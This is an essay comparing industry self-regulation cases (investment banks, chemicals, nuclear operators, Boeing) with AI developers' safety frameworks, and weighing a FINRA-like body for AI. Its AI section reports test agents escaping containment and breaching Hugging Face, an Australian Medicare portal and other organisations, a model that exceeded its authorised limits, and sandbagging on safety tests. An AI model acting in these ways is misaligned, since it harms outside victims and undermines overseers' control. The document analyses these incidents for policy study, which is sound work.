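In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting the largest American investment banks choose whether it would supervise their whole business. Its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme covered Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The SEC already regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but it had no legal power to impose supervision on the parent companies.

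The banks had good reasons to join. As SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority* explains, membership let their European operations avoid EU oversight. Members could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage subsidiaries needed.

The SEC wrote the programme's rules and its staff checked compliance, but a bank that disliked their demands could leave. In September 2008, the SEC's inspector general reported that staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce the risk. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital requirement when it nearly ran out of cash in March 2008. The requirement compared the bank's capital with its risks, but the immediate danger was that lenders would stop renewing its short-term loans.

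Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme on 26 September 2008. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the past six months had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work", because banks could withdraw whenever they liked. By then the programme had no banks left to supervise, since Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

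Cox had been asking Congress for more power, which gave him a motive to blame the program's voluntary design. The inspector general put much of the blame on the SEC's own staff, and none of the five banks had left the program before the crisis, though all were free to. Still, regulators have a reason to demand less of a bank that can leave their supervision.

There is weaker evidence for the claim, often made by critics, that the programme also let the banks borrow much more than before. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that several of the banks had borrowed more relative to their equity in 1998 than in 2006.

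### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry for this and other accidents. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

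The American chemical makers' trade association adopted a code of management practices called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to follow it. The code contained more than 100 practices, covering matters from worker safety to emergency plans. It required companies to reduce waste but let them decide by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this requirement with a plan to use less paper in its offices.

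Members checked their own compliance and sent the association a yearly report signed by their chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

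King and Lenox could measure the results because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, giving the most poisonous chemicals more weight and comparing each plant's emissions with what one would expect from its size and industry.

Members had higher emissions for their size and sector than non-members when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak. King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions appear higher.

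The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have advertised impressive progress under Responsible Care even if the programme had contributed nothing. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the association. If so, the programme may have done more to protect its members' reputations than to change their behaviour.

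The programme has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before members needed outside certification. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants.

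Moral hazard is one possible explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so a manager who learns a safer method at an industry workshop has a reason to use it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Sharing good methods may be enough to prevent losses that companies bear themselves, but preventing losses to other people requires some form of pressure.

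The association tried to provide that pressure by requiring every member, from 2005, to be certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Any large benefit should have been visible in samples of this size, but these results don't rule out a small one.

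The disappointing results have at least two plausible explanations. First, the auditors certified that a company had a suitable management system, which it could have without cutting its emissions. Second, a company could pass much of the audit by obeying the law, because the law had come to require most of what the code did. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

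### How nuclear operators inspected one another

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do this, and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the institute's first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

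The institute writes standards for running a plant that go beyond the legal minimum, especially in training and management. About every two years, it sends around 20 people to each site for roughly two weeks. Some are its own staff, and others are engineers on loan from competing plants. They watch people work as well as read documents, so a company can't pass with paperwork alone. The visiting engineers also take useful ideas back to their own plants.

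Each plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Rees describes an annual meeting at which the institute's president showed the grades to the industry's chief executives, company by company. Executives with poor grades had to sit among the peers whose opinion they valued most, who all knew that a bad plant endangered their own plants. The public doesn't see the grades. This secrecy encourages plant staff to speak frankly to the inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient.

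Poor grades also cost operators money, because a mutual insurer that covers damage to their own plants takes the grades into account when setting premiums. The insurer requires the operators it covers to belong to the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

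The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the institute depended on the public regulator. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. The following January, with the plant still closed, the institute's president sent the utility a scathing letter about its management. The utility's two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the utility was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

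The American nuclear industry's performance improved. In 1980 the average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by 2000 less than once a year. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% of their potential to 88%. No American reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

Rees credits the institute with much of the improvement in safety, but this is hard to prove. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants during the same years. Operators had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns too, because an idle reactor earns nothing. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that opening electricity markets to competition and bringing reactors under fewer owners had raised output by about 10%.

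The measures are also imperfect. Unexpected shutdowns happen often enough to count, but a reactor can run smoothly for years while a serious fault develops. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002, after both the institute and the NRC had missed it. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to wait until February. Its inspector general later found that a wish to save the operator money had strongly influenced the decision.

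### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards for American aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed the employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people did this work around the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw them. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, fine Boeing or take back the delegated work.

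There are serious arguments for delegation. The FAA would need far more engineers to examine every part of an airliner, and the people who know the design best already work for the manufacturer. Delegation also coincided with an excellent safety record. No large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

The 737 MAX was an older aircraft updated with larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The software relied on one sensor, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed,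 killing 346 people in total.

Several official inquiries examined how the 737 MAX was certified. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start of the project. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. The FAA was handing more of the checking to Boeing in the same year that the company made MCAS more powerful.

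An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's submissions had not made later changes to the system clear to everyone who needed to know about them. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee found stronger evidence of that conflict in 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees reported possible undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling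 their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training the 737 MAX required. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial. Having the FAA's own staff do more of the certification work would not have solved the whole problem, because they might still have received incomplete information.

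Although some inquiries condemned delegation, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was sound and that Boeing and the FAA had followed it. The committee recommended keeping delegation and improving it. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing chose for this work and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them.

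The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let the company resume this work in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing it in the others. This lets officials compare how often the two groups find faults.

### What the better cases had in common

Rees's argument about shared reputation can be put into a short calculation. Suppose an accident at any of n equal companies would cost the industry L, divided equally among them, and a precaution reduces the chance of an accident by d. The precaution is worth d × L to the industry, but only d × L/n to the company that pays for it. Now suppose an inspector has a probability q of catching a company that skips the precaution, which then pays a penalty of S. The company will take a precaution that costs c if

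d × L/n + q × S > c

Suppose an accident would cost the industry $10 billion, and a precaution costing $10 million makes it one percentage point less likely. The precaution reduces the industry's expected losses by $100 million. If five companies split those losses equally, a company that takes the precaution saves $20 million, which is more than it spends. With 50 companies it saves only $2 million, so it skips the precaution. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it, and the penalty is $20 million, the expected benefit of taking the precaution rises to $12 million and the company takes it.

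The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the industry, because L includes only what the industry would lose. It also assumes that an industry can protect its reputation only by preventing accidents. King and Lenox doubt this for the chemical industry, where an association can try to improve public opinion instead of reducing pollution. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) also warns of adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join.

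| Case | Shared reputation | Companies | What the checkers could see | Sanctions in practice | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German banks' loan models | Weak | 45 | The estimates, but not every judgement behind them | Orders to correct a model | Approved the models |
| The SEC's investment banks | Weak before the crisis | 5 | Many of the warning signs | Almost none | Could not make parent companies take part |
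| Responsible Care before 2005 | Strong | 130 to 160 | Members' reports on themselves | Gentle pressure from other members | Regulated pollution separately |
| Nuclear operators | Very strong | About 55 at first | People at work in the plant | Peer pressure, premiums and shutdowns | Had its own inspectors and could close a plant |
| Boeing and the 737 MAX | Weak | 1 | Less than Boeing's engineers knew | Mild before the crashes | Relied heavily on Boeing's staff |

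Self-regulation can go badly even when few companies are involved, as it did with the five in the SEC's programme and with Boeing on its own. Companies in a small industry also don't always share a reputation. Airlines that lost confidence in Boeing could order from Airbus, so Airbus had little reason to help its rival improve. The few leading AI developers may or may not share a reputation, depending on whether the public blames an accident on AI in general or on one company.

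Boeing also shows that a company can have a lot to lose and still take too little care. The 737 MAX crisis cost it more than $20 billion. Its managers evidently did not expect this, just as many bankers did not expect the crash of 2008. Fear of an accident restrains people only if they think it could happen to them, which is one reason to have inspectors who don't share the company's confidence.

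Nuclear operators also had the advantage that, in the institute's first years, most of them were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated. A utility could help another plant without losing customers to it, and it could usually recover the cost of new safety measures through its prices. Companies that compete for the same customers have more reason to keep what they learn to themselves and to save money on precautions.

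In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King later concluded from research on many industries that effective programmes have impartial checks, a forum for changing the rules, and outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The certification of chemical companies after 2005 suggests that impartial checks achieve little if they cover only procedures. The nuclear inspectors, by contrast, looked at how people actually ran the plant, and a bad grade had consequences.

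Of these cases, only the nuclear industry had all five conditions in the table, except perhaps small numbers, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The public regulator probably mattered most, because Peach Bottom's managers could put up with bad grades from their peers but could not run a reactor without the NRC's permission.

A regulator that can step in when an industry polices itself also has to be willing to act. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA could have grounded every American 737 MAX, but it relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the fix. It did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

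## Have AI developers kept their own safety promises?

The FAA was slow to ground the 737 MAX, but it clearly had the legal power to do so. Congress has given no agency a comparable power over frontier models, so since 2023 the main limits on American developers have come from their own safety frameworks. In 2026 some models approached or crossed the thresholds in those frameworks, and outsiders could compare what the companies had promised with what they did.

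### How a safety framework works

A safety framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a promised safeguard, and someone who decides whether the safeguard is good enough. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the ability to guide a chemistry student through making a chemical weapon, because it worries that its model could do this. The developer asks chemists to test how much the model helps. It promises that if the model helps a lot, it will add filters against such requests and strong protection against theft. Someone at the company then decides whether the filters work well enough to release the model.

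OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI promises strong safeguards before it releases a "High" model, one that makes an existing danger much worse. If a model is "Critical", meaning that it creates an unprecedented danger, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One sign that it is Critical is that developing a new generation of models takes only a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

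The framework did not specify the Critical safeguards, but it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had done so. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and others for AI that could sabotage work people rely on heavily and for AI that could automate research. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the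 report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and adds one for harmful manipulation. Early-warning tests should identify a model before it reaches a level. The company's own governance bodies then review a written argument that the model is safe enough to release.

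All three companies make the final decision internally. The tests can also miss things. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should assume a higher level of ability if they can't rule out "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it could. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, rates it above the old version but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and criticizes it for never specifying how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

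### Scores for the promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same promises in 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and publishing reports on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

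The research team turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect disloyal insiders. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the wording of the promises left a good deal of room for interpretation.

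OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry association.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this would be a serious weakness if the scores reflected what the companies do. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that generate either, so they had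 little chance of failing.

These scores measure what companies publish, so they can be too low. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves and only one of the eight promises required public reporting. The scores can also be too high. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because it helps sell the models.

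OpenAI ranked highest in Wang and colleagues' study of AI companies' promises to the White House, but about a year and a half after the study's cut-off date, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The study did not assess whether a company could contain its models during a test, because the promises barely covered this.

A promise to publish something by a certain time is easier to check. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google called the early release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google denied breaking it.

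In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers on a wider range of practices. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. The grades reflect the quality of a company's safety practices, so a company that had promised little could keep every promise and still get a low grade.

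### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and releasing its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Such a pause could have cost the company a great deal. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February with a version that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

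Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and its own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, although that is the situation Anthropic fears. In that case, the company says only that it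 would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a single company, but every other company can use it too. Suppose three developers would each pause if the other two did, but none can be sure what the others will do. All three carry on, and each can truthfully say that pausing alone would have achieved little. OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025, saying it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival, but if the rival's safeguards are poor, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still keep that promise.

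Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose, for any model, between pausing and going ahead without the safeguards. For that reason, and because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, it did not break the promise. Anyone who had opposed regulation on the grounds that Anthropic would stop voluntarily had relied on a promise that its board could change without asking anyone outside the company.

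The revision also has a reasonable defence, since a company that expects to abandon a strict promise under pressure is more honest if it says so beforehand. The new policy adds regular risk reports, and Anthropic must give the full reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public versions misled readers. About once a year, it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

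Anthropic has made smaller changes more often, and published five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the company gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. Others made the policy easier to satisfy. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying a security standard, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from the model's many users, and that few employees could steal a model.

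In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated research. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual speed. The tools have doubled the pace, but the threshold isn't crossed, because progress as a whole hasn't accelerated. This distinction is sensible because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. But outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or moving one that its models are about to cross.

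### When agents got out during tests

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company had deliberately lowered some safeguards while testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

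It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its framework. Many of the promised safeguards apply when the company releases a model or uses one internally on a large scale, and a test with many agents may or may not count as large-scale use. The developers of these frameworks worried most about what customers would do with a finished model, but in this case a model that was unavailable to customers harmed another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

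OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. An automated system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found this reasoning doesn't always show what a model is trying to do.

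Other developers had similar incidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had breached real systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic said that they had breached three organisations and that the tests went back to April. Meta has disclosed incidents of the same kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Containment was therefore a weakness across the industry, including at the companies that scored best on their 2023 promises.

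Both OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on what had gone wrong. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the public had not known about its breaches. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could not have kept its part secret for long.

OpenAI was slower to notify another victim. In August it learned of an intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. For at least ten days, and perhaps almost six weeks, the government lacked information it could have used to check for damage. A company may need time to confirm what its agents did, but it can warn a victim before it finishes investigating.

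None of the White House promises set a deadline for warning victims. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but they report it to the state rather than to the victims. The law's definition mainly covers incidents that injure people or make a catastrophe more likely, so an intrusion abroad that injured nobody may not count.

### Pauses before harm and after it

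A published framework is weak evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company can publish one too. A pause is better evidence because it costs money, but less so after a public disaster, when even a careless company will usually stop.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a worrying result in a private test, a careful company would pause 80% of the time and a careless one 20%. If the company pauses, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to 80%. After a widely reported attack, a careful company might pause 95% of the time and a careless one 80%, so a pause would raise the estimate only to 54%.

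The table lists the main pauses and restrictions of 2026.

| When | What the company held back | What led to it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected partners | The model's cyber abilities | Before |
| July | OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | After |
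| August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that missed its new security standards | Its own tests of Astra | Before |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August | The attack and the Astra tests | Partly after |
| August | Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Breaches by its own models | After |
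| September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got limited internet access | After a breach, but with little known damage |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests | Before |
| November | Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Concern about the pace of progress | Before |

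OpenAI applied its framework to Astra in August. After a few days of evaluations, the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements but continued some training and testing under stricter rules.

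Whether this was the promised halt in development depends on how one reads the framework. The framework required OpenAI to stop only until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI was defining stricter security rules during those weeks. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it began the release two days later. OpenAI can reasonably claim to have followed its framework, but largely because the framework had not defined the most important standard, so the company could set it after seeing the model.

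Still, these restrictions took computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company's second pause in three months. A developer that cared only about speed would probably have fixed the fault and carried on with everything else.

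The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and the company gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Several governments were also watching OpenAI closely at the time, which would have made even a careless company more cautious.

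Anthropic decided to limit access to Mythos in April, before any of the year's public incidents, so the decision is less likely to have been a response to scandal. The company gave up sales to everyone it excluded, though the arrangement also brought it valuable customers. Its six-week delay in November is harder to judge, because Amodei had publicly demanded a slower pace and would have looked foolish if his own company had not slowed down at all.

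All of this evidence is incomplete because companies announce when they pause over a worrying test result, but seldom when they continue despite one. If a developer paused after three bad tests and ignored seven others, the public might hear only of the three. An outsider would need the full list of test results to tell a careful company from one that publicises only its pauses.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. These documents would show what a company knew when it decided to go ahead, if outsiders could read them. OpenAI describes full safety cases, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, as an aspiration it is still working towards.

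### Can a court hold a developer to its word?

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from practices he calls risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". He also says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its agents under strict controls, while it missed or ignored earlier signs that they were escaping.

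OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and the figure of 80 could include incidents that differ greatly in seriousness.

Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Neither was written for AI. If he wins, a company that tells the public it constantly monitors its tests could be liable for failing to do so, even if no AI law requires monitoring. Breaking a safety promise would then be much riskier than it has been so far.

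Legal action over broken promises could also discourage companies from making clear ones. A prosecutor can check "we will monitor every test" more easily than "we aim to monitor higher-risk tests", so lawyers will tend to prefer the second wording. Vague promises already cause problems without any lawsuit. Altman said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the access employees have, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed in November give them less.

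Developers also set out their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what laws such as the EU's AI Act require, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise addresses California's frontier AI law in separate documents. That law requires large developers to follow the framework they publish to comply with it, but it may not require them to keep a stricter promise that appears only in a voluntary document.

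## Could a self-regulatory body modelled on finance work for AI?

A developer that keeps a strict safety promise can lose business to one that made no such promise. An industry body could remove that disadvantage by holding every developer to the same rules. Most proposals for such a body use FINRA as their model, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

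### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress authorised brokers' associations to regulate their own members, and FINRA descends from the one that registered in 1939. Firms that trade securities for the public must join, so a firm that leaves FINRA can no longer do that business. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's, and the money comes from industry fees.

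FINRA writes most of the detailed rules on brokers' conduct, but substantial changes go through public comment and need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, though it seldom does (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's board includes twelve public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and ten governors from the industry.

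Suppose a broker puts a retired teacher's savings into a speculative fund because it pays a high commission. If the teacher complains or an examiner notices, FINRA can demand documents from the broker and ban the broker for refusing. Most cases end in a settlement. Otherwise the case goes to a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, which can order a fine, repayment, a suspension or a permanent ban. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

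The SEC did not always have so much control. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress gave it more power in 1975 to alter the private bodies' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly, because self-regulation had left gaps. A private regulator that starts with wide freedom may lose some of it later, but in this case it took Congress almost four decades.

### FINRA's record

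The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied about 1.2 million financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints, penalties from regulators, and dismissals over alleged wrongdoing. The share was more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

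Nobody knows how high these figures would have been without FINRA, and a firm may settle a complaint that has no merit. FINRA also published the records that made the study possible. The repeat offences are harder to excuse, because FINRA's own files showed which advisers were most likely to offend, and it had the power to ban them. It later gave itself the power to label firms with bad records as "restricted" and make them set money aside.

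An older scandal involved many members at once. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar in the early 1990s, but William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for failing to police its members. According to Thomas's first essay, the scandal led the SEC to require more public members on its governing board.

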